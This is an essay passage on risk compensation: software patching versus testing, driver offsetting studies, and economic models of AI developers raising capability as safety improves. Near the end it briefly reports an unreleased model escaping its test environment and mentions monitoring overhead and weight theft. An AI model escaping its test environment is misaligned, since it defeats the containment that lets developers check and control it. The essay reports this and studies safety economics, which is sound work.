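The customers in this example each lose $5 to faults whether or not the vendor patches. All their gain comes from getting the product sooner. The result is the same in the rows with free fixes above, and it helps explain why a buggier release can be the better product.

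The monopolist in *Sell First, Fix Later*, however, releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. This is probably because monopolists keep prices up by selling to fewer people, and a smaller market makes patching less worthwhile. If the vendor above raised its price and sold to only 50,000 of its 100,000 potential customers, patching would be worth $229,000 to those customers, so the vendor would not buy the $300,000 system. Everyone who bought the product would then wait nine weeks longer for a more thoroughly debugged version than they needed.

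*Patching the Cloud* finds that vendors of hosted software may leave fewer defects after patching than is socially efficient.

Competition leads to earlier release. In the 2003 version, the competitor that offers customers more value always enters earlier than a monopolist would. It is harder to tell whether real competitors do this, because outsiders can usually see when a patch came out but not how long the vendor tested. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) measured quality by how long vendors took to patch. They compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors and found that competition affected patching times. The number of vendors with the same flaw mattered even when those vendors sold in different markets. This suggests that competition influences how vendors handle faults after release, but it doesn't show that they tested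 less beforehand.

The result about monopolists is easy to apply too broadly. According to August and Niculescu, total sales in the 2006 model depend on the release time and the level of patching. In such a model, faults matter to the vendor because they put customers off. Harm to people who never buy the product doesn't reduce sales, and neither does harm that customers don't connect with the product.

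Adding such harm can reverse the conclusion. In the example, the monopolist without a patching system leaves 5 faults, while the best number with patching is 12.5. Suppose each fault also costs strangers $2 for every customer, and patching reduces this loss by the same 60%. The best number is then about 4, so a monopolist that still leaves 5 is testing too little. The finding that vendors are too cautious is fairly persuasive for a word processor that sometimes crashes, but much less so for hospital software that can leak patients' records.

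### When testing less is justified

All of this depends on the maker being able to estimate $h$ and on someone being able to compensate for it. Lost work, refunds and a day's downtime meet these conditions reasonably well. The harm also needs an upper limit, because an average is not much use when a single fault could do more harm than all the others combined.

Cheaper fixes justify less testing only if they reach the people at risk, since the harm $h$ keeps growing until users install the patch. The maker also has to bear that harm or act as if it did. In the example, a maker that ignored $h$ would do no testing once fixes cost $2,000, because even with 100 faults in the product, testing would cost more than the fixes it saved.

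Finally, faults have to be noticeable in use. Users have a reason to complain when a program crashes, but a payroll program may underpay some staff by a few dollars for years, and a cheap fix is useless for a fault that nobody has noticed. August and Niculescu allow for this in their model, where some bugs stay undetected for as long as the vendor supports the product.

Suppose that a fifth of the faults in the original example are never found and that each of these does $200,000 of harm over the product's life. The maker should then test for 27.7 weeks instead of 23. Cutting the cost of a fix to $2,000 would shorten testing by only two weeks, rather than four and a half, because the savings apply only to faults that are found.

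These conditions apply more to kinds of fault than to whole products. The same program may have a misplaced button and a flaw that silently exposes passwords. Users will report the button on the first day and the maker can move it by the second, so cheap fixes are a good reason to spend less time looking for faults like that. A maker that was rationally substituting later fixes for testing would therefore cut some kinds of test more than others, and might even move some testers onto the password flaw.

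### Harm that no fix can undo

Even a small chance of severe, permanent harm can dominate the calculation. Suppose one fault in a thousand does $100 million of damage that nobody can repair. This adds $100,000 to the average harm per fault, and the best testing time for the original product rises from 23 weeks to 34. Cheaper fixes now make very little difference, since cutting $f$ from $20,000 to $2,000 shortens testing by only 1.3 weeks. (This still assumes a maker that could pay the $100 million, which many could not.)

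Treating permanent harm as a larger $h$ leaves out another reason for caution, which is that the maker may learn something before it commits. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for environmental decisions, such as whether to build on a wilderness. Someone who preserves the land can still build on it next year, but someone who builds can't restore the wilderness. The case for waiting is stronger if information about the consequences will arrive in the meantime, as Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*.

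Economists call the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment can't be undone and there is an opportunity to learn.

For example, suppose a product is worth $10 million if it is sound, but there is a 10% chance that it has a fault that would cause a net loss of $50 million, with no way of undoing the damage. Releasing it now has an expected value of

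$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$$

or $4 million. That is positive, so a maker that considered only whether to release would go ahead. But suppose another round of testing would cost $1 million, including the delay, and would reveal for certain whether the fault was there. The maker could then cancel the release if necessary, and the expected value would be $0.9 \times 10 - 1 = 8$, or $8 million. Waiting is twice as valuable as a release that already looked worthwhile.

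If the maker could withdraw the product and limit the net loss to $2 million, releasing now would be worth $8.8 million and waiting would still be worth $8 million. Releasing now is the better choice as long as the loss would be less than $10 million. A fix that limits the damage weakens the option-value argument for waiting because it makes the release more reversible.

Waiting is valuable only if the maker learns something. In *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989), option value can't exceed the value of the information in the overall decision. If the extra testing in the example had only a 20% chance of catching the fault, waiting would be worth $4 million, no better than releasing at once. With a lower chance, releasing at once would be better, even though the possible harm would be just as permanent. Delay can also do permanent harm, such as when patients die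 before a medical device becomes available. The $1 million cost of waiting would have to include that harm.

Arrow and Fisher also assume that information arrives whether or not anyone builds, which Hanemann calls "independent learning". This assumption fits laboratory testing but not faults that appear only when customers use the product, because the maker could delay release indefinitely without learning about them.

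A limited release may then be better than either waiting or releasing to everyone. In a later paper, Hanemann notes that some conclusions about option value need modifying when development can be partial instead of all or nothing. In the example, a trial with 1% of customers would put $500,000 at risk instead of $50 million, if the damage is proportional to the number of users. Some damage isn't proportional, because a single customer given an open-weight model can make the trial irreversible by passing on a copy.

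## Evidence that people offset safety improvements

A maker that tests until another week of testing would cost more than it saves will test less whenever the cost of a fault falls. Real people may respond less than that, or not at all. Most of the evidence is about drivers, and researchers have argued over it since 1975.

### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

In the mid-1960s the US government began to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without these devices. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubted the studies' assumption that people would drive the safer cars just as they had driven the old ones.

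Peltzman tried to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. Using US data from 1947 to 1972, he fitted an equation to the years before regulation, relating the death rate to alcohol, youth, speed, income, the cost of an accident and a time trend. As Vrolix describes, Peltzman then projected the equation forward and compared the result with actual deaths. He found no sign that the rules had reduced deaths.

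He put this result forward "most confidently", in a passage that the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes. He had weaker evidence about who gained and who lost. His data over time suggested that the devices saved some occupants' lives while pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents increased, but his comparison of different places did not show this pattern. His abstract, reprinted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, calls the offsets "virtually complete".

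Peltzman's theory doesn't require a complete offset. LibreTexts works through a simple version in which drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and so on, with unrealistically high risks to make the effect easy to see. If $r$ is the risk of an accident and $S$ measures the car's safety features, the driver gets intensity $I = Sr$ and chooses $r$ to maximise

$$(1-r)\,I = S\,r(1-r)$$

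The best $r$ is 50% however safe the car is, because $S$ multiplies the whole expression. If $S$ doubles, an engineer who expects driving to stay the same predicts that the risk will fall to 25%. Instead, the driver doubles the intensity and the risk stays at 50%.

That result comes entirely from the assumed preferences. Suppose instead that extra intensity has diminishing value to the driver, so that $I$ is worth $I/(1+I)$. Doubling $S$ then reduces the risk from 41% to 37%, whereas the risk would have fallen to 21% if the driver had not changed their driving. The offset fraction is 0.77, but it would differ under other preferences.

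### Later studies of traffic deaths

Peltzman's conclusion depends on the accuracy of his projection. If the rules cut deaths by 10%, but he also underestimated deaths without them by 10%, the rules would seem to have done nothing. H. C. Joksch criticized the projection in Joksch and Peltzman (1976), *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, which includes Peltzman's reply. Joksch reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. He objected that some of the variables were arbitrary choices, some were correlated with each other, and important factors were missing. When two variables move together, it is hard to estimate their separate effects, and a projection that depends on those estimates can be badly wrong.

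In *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"* (Robertson, 1977), Robertson also argued that Peltzman had used death rates that combined groups he should have separated, and poor proxies for how people drove. When Robertson accounted for the involvement of cars and motorcycles separately and removed the distorting measures, the model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no evidence of riskier driving in the regulated cars.

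Some later economists did find an offset, but a much smaller one. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and added variables such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but it was far too small to cancel the decline among occupants. They concluded that the devices' engineering effects "appear to swamp" drivers' response.

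Other researchers disagreed about whether there was any offset. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset, though his later studies of seat-belt use did find some. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, compared 2,627 US counties in 1970 and 1980 and found no significant effect of safety-device rules on deaths, which he took as some support for offsetting. This null result seems like weak evidence to me, because noisy data would also hide a real benefit.

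Studies of seat-belt laws have looked more closely at people outside the car. After Britain made belts compulsory in January 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin, the statisticians who calculated these figures, did not rule out other causes. William Evans and John Graham studied all 50 US states from 1975 to 1987. According to Vrolix, they found that belt laws cut occupant deaths by about 8%, much as engineers had predicted, but that 8.7% more pedestrians died in states with weaker enforcement.

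Those two American findings are hard to reconcile. If belted drivers killed more pedestrians because they were driving less carefully, they should also have hit more cars and trees, and the fall in occupant deaths should have been smaller than predicted. Something else may have contributed to the pedestrian deaths.

Peltzman later called the 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work". In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to redo it. He also said the remaining debate is about how large the response is in specific cases. Randall Kroszner, another Chicago economist, writes in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* that seat belts saved lives, although more reckless driving offset part of the benefit.

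### Racing drivers and taxi drivers

National death rates cover different roads, weather and drivers. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the American stock-car series, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* because racing removes much of this variation. Sobel explained in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that they could observe the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as the cars became safer.

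*NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (Building Speed, 2015) reports that, in data from 1972 to 1993, a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. Five drivers with long careers also had more accidents as their cars improved, though injuries still fell. If "10% safer" means a 10% lower chance of injury in each accident, and accidents rise by 2%, injuries fall to $0.90 \times 1.02 = 0.918$ of their previous level. This is a drop of 8.2% instead of 10%, so the offset fraction is 0.18.

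Andrew Maness found a stronger response in 662 races from 1994 to 2013. The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014) reports that recklessness rose by as much as 3.8% for each 10% improvement in safety, which would make the offset fraction about 0.34 on the same assumptions. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which would be a complete offset.

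Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, treated a major NASCAR safety rule, which required drivers to wear head-and-neck restraints, as a natural experiment. They found that the rule led to more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, Econlib notes, but the restraints did not protect pit crews from the additional accidents.

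The best-known trial on ordinary roads tested anti-lock brakes on taxis in Munich. These brakes keep the wheels turning under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. An analysis of past German crashes had predicted that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes. Random assignment matters here because people who buy a safety feature may already drive differently from people who don't.

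The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, cornered more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and caused more situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, nevertheless thinks the brakes probably reduced harm, because the accidents they seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented. The change in driving therefore offset all of the expected reduction in the number of accidents, but probably only part of the reduction in harm.

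Other studies of anti-lock brakes have had mixed results. Oslo taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. But NHTSA gave volunteers instrumented cars for two months, one with anti-lock brakes and one without, and found no significant difference in how they drove.

A safety feature can prevent fewer accidents than expected even if drivers don't become more reckless. In data from five American states, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because the car behind couldn't stop as fast. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, suggested that some drivers, particularly older men and women, couldn't get the full benefit of the brakes even when they knew about them.

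### Helmets and driver assistance

Evidence on bicycle helmets mostly goes against risk compensation. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues reviewed 23 studies based on surveys, crashes or experiments in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2019). Eighteen did not support the hypothesis, three had mixed results and two supported it. Ten found that people who wore helmets cycled more safely, but this may be because careful people are more likely to wear them. Counting studies also reveals little about the size of any effect. Radun, Radun and colleagues argue in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (2018) that other researchers uncritically repeated one study's false conclusion in support of risk compensation.

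Driver assistance gives more reason for concern. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, but early systems could not detect a stationary queue. In a simulator, drivers using the system reacted too late to such queues and hit them more often than drivers without it, even though the researchers had told them about the limitation. In another test, four of twelve drivers collided with the car ahead when the system failed. More recently, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT found signs of disengagement among drivers who had become comfortable with automation, according to Streetsblog's *Drivers More Reckless When Their Cars Have More 'Safe' AV Tech* (2020). These drivers had stopped paying attention to a task that the car usually handled, but they weren't necessarily choosing to take a risk.

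### Why most researchers reject risk homeostasis

Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis holds that people adjust their behavior to keep risk at the level they are willing to accept. On this view, better brakes and roads can't reduce accidents for long, and only measures that lower the accepted level of risk, such as rewards for accident-free driving, can.

Supporters of the idea that people aim for a fixed level of risk often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply, then accident rates returned to their earlier level over about a year. This suggests that people take more care when a road feels dangerous, but it doesn't show that they aim for a fixed level of risk, because drivers who were just being cautious on unfamiliar roads would have produced the same figures.

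Long-term trends are much harder for the theory to explain. Evans notes that US deaths per mile were more than 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988. Wilde's target is risk per hour, not per mile, and cars became faster, but even if people travelled three times as far per hour by 1988, their hourly risk would still have fallen by about 70%. Risk also varies greatly within a single trip, since junctions are far more dangerous than the roads between them.

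Evans sorted 24 changes to traffic systems by how road users responded, which he measured as the offset fraction with its sign reversed. The outcomes included complete offset, but some changes had the expected effect, some had less, and a few made people less safe. He puts the offset for compulsory seat belts between −0.2 and 0.1, where a negative number means that people became more careful.

Wilde's theory gives no clear way to measure the target, so a defender could reply that the target must have fallen and explain away almost any result in this way. Most researchers accept only that road users adapt to some safety measures.

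### What makes the offset larger

Studies of drivers support Hedlund's view that people must notice a protection before they respond to it. Evans found no case in which a change invisible to road users, such as reinforcing beams inside car doors, produced a measurable response. In a Canadian experiment with 81 people, those who had seen what anti-lock brakes could do drove faster around a curve than those who hadn't.

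People must also have something to gain from offsetting a safety improvement. Noticing it is not enough, since everyone who fastens a seat belt notices it. In one experiment, Evans and a colleague changed how quickly a test car could accelerate and asked drivers when they would still cross in front of an oncoming car. The faster setting gave drivers an extra half-second of safety, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting smaller gaps, which is an offset fraction of 0.74.

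Drivers are usually free to respond to a safety improvement by driving less carefully, because police can't watch every road. They are especially likely to do so if they were already compensating for the danger. Someone who slowed down for a narrow road will probably speed up when the council widens it.

Frequent small losses seem to influence behaviour more than rare terrible ones. Evans argues that the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control speed than the chance of dying. That may be another reason drivers adapt more to better brakes than to air bags.

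A safety measure can leave people worse off when they overestimate how much it protects them. In a five-year study of pedestrian crossings, drivers hit 177 people at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the risk to each pedestrian was still about twice as high there. The paint apparently made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful.

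### From drivers to companies

A company deciding how much to test is more like a racing driver than a commuter. Evans doubts that ordinary drivers calculate much. He finds it hard to imagine a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. A racing driver, by contrast, gains a lot from going slightly faster and has to judge the risk. Software companies also compete on time, and they can see what a patch and a week of testing cost. If they tested thoroughly because repairs used to be expensive, they may test less when repairs become cheap, just as a driver who slowed down for a narrow road may speed up when it widens.

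The biggest difference between drivers and companies is that drivers are in the car when it crashes. Even a NASCAR driver with an excellent neck restraint has good reason to avoid a wall. A company's managers may lose sales or face a lawsuit, but a faulty product is unlikely to injure them. The people it could injure outside the company are therefore more like the pit crew than the driver. A fix that mainly saves the maker money is like the neck restraint, because it gives the maker a reason to take more risk without protecting anyone else. A fix that reaches users quickly does protect them, so some of the benefit may remain even if the company tests less.

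The numbers from the driving studies shouldn't be applied to product makers, because none of those studies measured an organisation's testing budget. In the simple testing model, when the cost of each fault halved, a maker that paid all the costs left twice as many faults, which is a complete offset. A maker that responded like Sobel and Nesbit's drivers would leave only about 14% more, since halving the cost is equivalent to about six and a half successive cuts of 10%, each adding 2%. It is unknown which response is closer to a real company's.

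Some features of companies should make them respond less than drivers do. A driver can speed up in a second, while a company may have to change written procedures, renegotiate contracts or overrule its own testers. Regulators and large customers can also require particular tests, which limits how much a company can adjust. A company that calculates carefully can also see reason to keep a test that looks expensive but prevents something worse. This helps outsiders only if the company counts their losses. If it doesn't, it may cut testing more consistently than any driver would offset a safety improvement.

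A company can also offset a safety improvement without its leaders deciding to. In Munich, one group of people fitted the taxis' brakes and another drove the taxis. Similarly, a software company may build a rollback system to make its product safer, but its product teams may then release riskier changes because they know they can reverse them.

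## Models of risk compensation among AI developers

Nobody has measured how much an AI developer's choices change when its systems become safer, but economists and political scientists have modeled what a rational developer would do. Depending on the model, a safety advance might deliver its full benefit, deliver only part of it, or leave risk higher than before. The result depends largely on how much capability the developer was already giving up for safety.

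### One developer

The simplest of these models is one that the economist Philip Trammell published in 2024. People outside an AI developer do an amount $S$ of safety work. The developer sees this and chooses $C$, which covers both how capable its system is and how widely it deploys the system. The system then either causes a catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is $e^{-C/S}$. The developer gets $C + k$ if everyone survives and nothing otherwise, so it chooses $C$ to maximise

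$$e^{-C/S}\,(C+k)$$

$C$ measures capability in units of benefit to the developer, and $C = 0$ is the most capable system that carries no risk. So $k$ is how much better the developer considers life with only riskless AI than a catastrophe. It is positive for almost anyone, since $k = 0$ would mean considering the two equally bad.

A little more capability raises the payoff by a proportion $1/(C+k)$ and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion $1/S$. The developer stops when these are equal, which gives

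$$C = S - k, \qquad \text{survival} = e^{-(1-k/S)}$$

(If $S$ is less than $k$, the developer sets $C$ to zero and survival is certain.)

When $k = 0$, survival is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, however much safety work anyone does. When $k$ is positive, more safety work makes survival less likely. For example, if $k = 1$ and $S = 2$, the developer chooses $C = 1$ and survival is 61%. If outsiders double $S$ to 4, the developer triples $C$ to 3 and survival falls to 47%. If the developer had kept $C$ at 1, the risk would have fallen from 39% to 22%, but it rises to 53%, an offset fraction of about 1.8.

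The developer gains by raising capability, since its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, compared with 1.56 if it had kept capability at 1. Doubling $S$ halves the risk attached to each extra unit of capability, so $C + k$ has to double before the developer stops adding capability. Since $k$ is fixed, $C$ must more than double. Trammell describes safety work as a cut in the price of capability, to which the developer responds by buying more.

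If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so very few people would die in crashes.

### What the result depends on

Flying did eventually become safer, though. Trammell's basic model doesn't allow for that, because it sets no limit on how much a developer can gain from more capability. An airline can't gain much by flying recklessly, and at any given time there is presumably some level of capability beyond which an AI developer gains nothing more. The table keeps $k = 1$ and adds a limit of $C = 3$.

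| Safety work, $S$ | Capability, no limit | Survival, no limit | Capability, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

When capability is limited, the probability of survival falls and then recovers as safety work increases. From $S = 4$ onwards, the developer has no more capability to add, so every improvement in safety reduces the risk. Survival returns to 0.61, its level at $S = 2$, only when $S$ reaches 6. Trammell expects this U-shape to be typical.

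The size of the effect also depends on the survival curve, and nobody knows the right curve for AI. Trammell mentions another, $1 - C^2/S$. When $k = 0$, survival on this curve is two thirds for any $S$. When $k = 1$, more safety work still lowers survival, but only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.75 as $S$ rises from 5 to 16.

The result also depends on timing, because in the model outsiders move first and the developer responds in full. If the developer had already settled on its next system, it would keep $C$ the same, and extra safety work would reduce the risk. Real developers respond after a lag, so a safety advance probably helps for a while before they compensate. Trammell points out that the same lag makes compensation hard to see, so a researcher who publishes a safety technique and sees no change in releases the next month has learned very little about whether developers will compensate.

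### Competition

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which several developers each pick a point on a curve showing the best performance available at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. But developers can also move along the new curve towards higher performance, and rivalry gives them more reason to. According to Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, this can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

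An invented example, much simpler than the published model, shows how. A developer with no rivals can earn $96 million from a cautious version of its system or $100 million from a bold one. The cautious version has a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the business, and the bold one 20%. The developer chooses the cautious version because it is worth more on average ($86.4 million against $80 million). A breakthrough then halves both risks. The cautious version is still worth more, at $91.2 million against $90 million, so the developer keeps it and the risk of disaster falls from 10% to 5%.

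Suppose two developers share this market. They earn $48 million each if both are cautious and $50 million each if both are bold. If only one is bold, it earns $53 million and the other earns $47 million. A disaster at either company ruins both. The table shows what one developer can expect to earn, in millions of dollars.

| | Rival cautious | Rival bold |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough: cautious | 38.9 | 33.8 |
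| Before the breakthrough: bold | 38.2 | 32.0 |
| After the breakthrough: cautious | 43.3 | 40.2 |
| After the breakthrough: bold | 45.3 | 40.5 |

The breakthrough changes each developer's best choice from caution to boldness, whatever its rival does. Both developers switch, and the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster stays at 19%. Each would earn more if both had stayed cautious, but neither can bring that about alone.

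If both had already been selling the bold version, with nothing bolder available, the breakthrough would have cut the combined risk from 36% to 19%. Modeling Cooperation likewise concludes from the published model that safety advances help most reliably when developers are *not* safety-conscious, because such developers are already at the limit of performance. For developers some way short of that limit, small advances may do nothing, and total safety improves only once an advance is large enough to bring them to it.

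A safety improvement can even raise total risk in the safety-performance model, as it can in Trammell's. Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice", since the improvement must work at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule must determine who wins the competition. Many safety techniques probably fail the first condition. A filter that works well on today's models may be useless on much stronger ones, in which case it gives developers little reason to build stronger models. Trammell likewise recommends work that makes moderately capable systems safer without doing the same for the most capable.

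### Leaders, laggards and the price of safety

Safety research increases risk more easily in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). They model two rival states racing to deploy a dangerous technology, though they note that firms face similar pressures. Each side can deploy its most powerful version, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait and learn. In one of their examples, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a side deploys it, neither side uses it before mastering it. Between 17% and 20%, they use it only when they are level. Below 17%, they always use it. Safety research that cut the chance per deployment from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, while a cut from 16% to 5% would make it less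 likely.

Part of this comes from the three-step capability scale, which lets a small change in risk cause a big jump in behaviour. That is a reason to discount the exact thresholds. But the general pattern is the same as in the other models, including one odd implication. Bitter rivals run a greater risk overall, but safety research is more likely to help them, because they would deploy their most powerful version anyway.

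The most dangerous competitor in this model is often one that is slightly behind, because a capable laggard can win only by cutting corners. A side that is far behind has so little chance of winning that it may as well wait, and one that has caught up can compete using a version it understands. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds this pattern when enmity is high. When enmity is only moderate, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race riskier. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the point about laggards, since players' unsafe choices followed the state of the race and not the level of risk. The same result fits poorly with risk compensation, which requires people to respond to the level of risk.

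How much performance a developer has to give up for safety matters as well. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have developers divide computing power between performance $p$ and safety $s$, where $s$ is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster:

$$s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}, \qquad p = B X_p^{\beta}$$

$X_s$ and $X_p$ are the amounts of computing power used for safety and performance, and $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both amounts, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19% when $\theta = 0.5$ but fall by 29% when $\theta = 2$. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes the race safer if $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$ and more dangerous if it is above.

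Jensen and colleagues also asked which developers an outsider should help. When the tradeoff is fairly severe, subsidising the more productive developer is better than subsidising its rival, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. When the tradeoff is very severe, subsidising nobody is better. Helping a developer that is only slightly more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes things worse. The researchers found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many parameter values, and did not prove them mathematically.

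All these models treat a safety improvement as a single thing, which may be a mistake. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate $g$, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster can strike only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which disasters then occur, $\alpha$ the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability and $\beta$ the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's (so these letters don't mean what they did a moment ago). With a constant $\lambda$, the firms can sustain a safe pace if

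$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

and all-out racing stops being an equilibrium if $\lambda > (1-g)\,\alpha$.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, these thresholds are 0.5 and 1. When $\lambda$ is 1.2, racing isn't an equilibrium. If disasters become rarer and $\lambda$ falls to 0.4, the firms can no longer sustain a safe pace, which is another case of risk compensation. But if safety knowledge then speeds up to $g = 0.9$, the thresholds drop to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium even with $\lambda$ at 0.4, because a firm gives up less growth by staying within what is safe. The effect of an advance therefore depends on whether it makes racing less dangerous or reduces the growth that firms give up to stay safe.

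### Do developers hold back at all?

The main objection to applying Trammell's model to AI is that developers can speed up in response to a safety advance only if safety concerns were slowing them down, a condition one critic called "meaningful restraint". The critic doubted that safety concerns were slowing developers in 2024 and thought they might never do so. If developers are already going at full speed, safety work reduces risk without prompting them to speed up, as in the lower rows of the table with a limit.

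The critic added that even if developers generally showed restraint, the greatest danger might be the one developer that underestimates the risk and goes ahead. Much safety research helps people agree on how dangerous a system is, which would restrain that developer. This kind of work doesn't increase $S$. A test that reveals a hidden danger makes the developer more cautious, and nobody offsets it by taking more risk.

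Trammell largely agreed. He thought developers were holding back very little, so his result mostly didn't apply yet. But he expected that to change if AI came to offer enormous benefits along with large risks, since a developer might then stop well short of what it could build.

AI developers have shown more restraint in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, the company held back a model that "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Fudenberg and Koh note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development and that the heads of several rival companies have voiced support.

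These events make it hard to maintain that developers give up nothing for safety, but they don't show that developers are far below what they would otherwise build, which Trammell's more alarming result requires. As a rough indication of scale, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. That sacrifice is real but not enormous, although the figure leaves out whatever the company loses from delays. Developers also give up little by supporting a slowdown while their rivals carry on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a calibrated model of three competing companies and finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule binding all of them, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. The safety accord that six AI and chip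 companies signed at the White House in September 2026 contains no limit on speed.

Some of the restraint also came from the US government. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the government asked OpenAI to stagger a release and approved access customer by customer. A developer can't offset a safety advance by deploying more widely if somebody else decides how widely it may deploy. However, the government could still offset the advance itself by relaxing the limit.

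A company's bar for release could determine whether better fixes lead it to release more capable systems. If the bar is a maximum level of estimated risk, and the estimate counts the company's ability to fix problems later, then better fixes let it release a more capable system at the same estimated risk, which is an offset fraction of 1 by its own reckoning. If the bar is a minimum standard of behaviour in tests before release, better fixes don't help a model clear it. A bar can also depend on how a company's risk compares with what rivals are already doing. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study of such policies, warns that if one company lowers its safeguards, many others could follow at once.

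All of this assumes that developers weigh safety against performance in a fairly orderly way. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes when they might not. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will tend to choose measures that satisfy those people, which may not be the most efficient ways to reduce risk. Such a company might not notice that a technical advance would let it increase capability at an acceptable level of risk. It might also treat a visible but useless safeguard as permission to increase capability further.

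### Fixes as a form of safety work

Trammell's model doesn't allow for fixes after release, because the catastrophe happens immediately. It could be extended to include them by supposing that a system can cause two kinds of disaster. One builds up slowly enough for the developer to stop it by withdrawing the system. The other happens too fast for anyone to react, or can't be undone, such as the theft of the system's weights. If the developer has no quick way to withdraw the system, both kinds are equally ruinous.

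In the earlier example with $S = 2$, the exponent in the survival formula was $0.5\,C$. Suppose slow disasters contribute $0.4\,C$ of that and fast ones contribute $0.1\,C$. A perfect withdrawal system removes the slow disasters and leaves $0.1\,C$, which is the same as raising $S$ from 2 to 10. A developer that was already at its limit of $C = 1$ would stay there, and total risk would fall from 39% to 10%.

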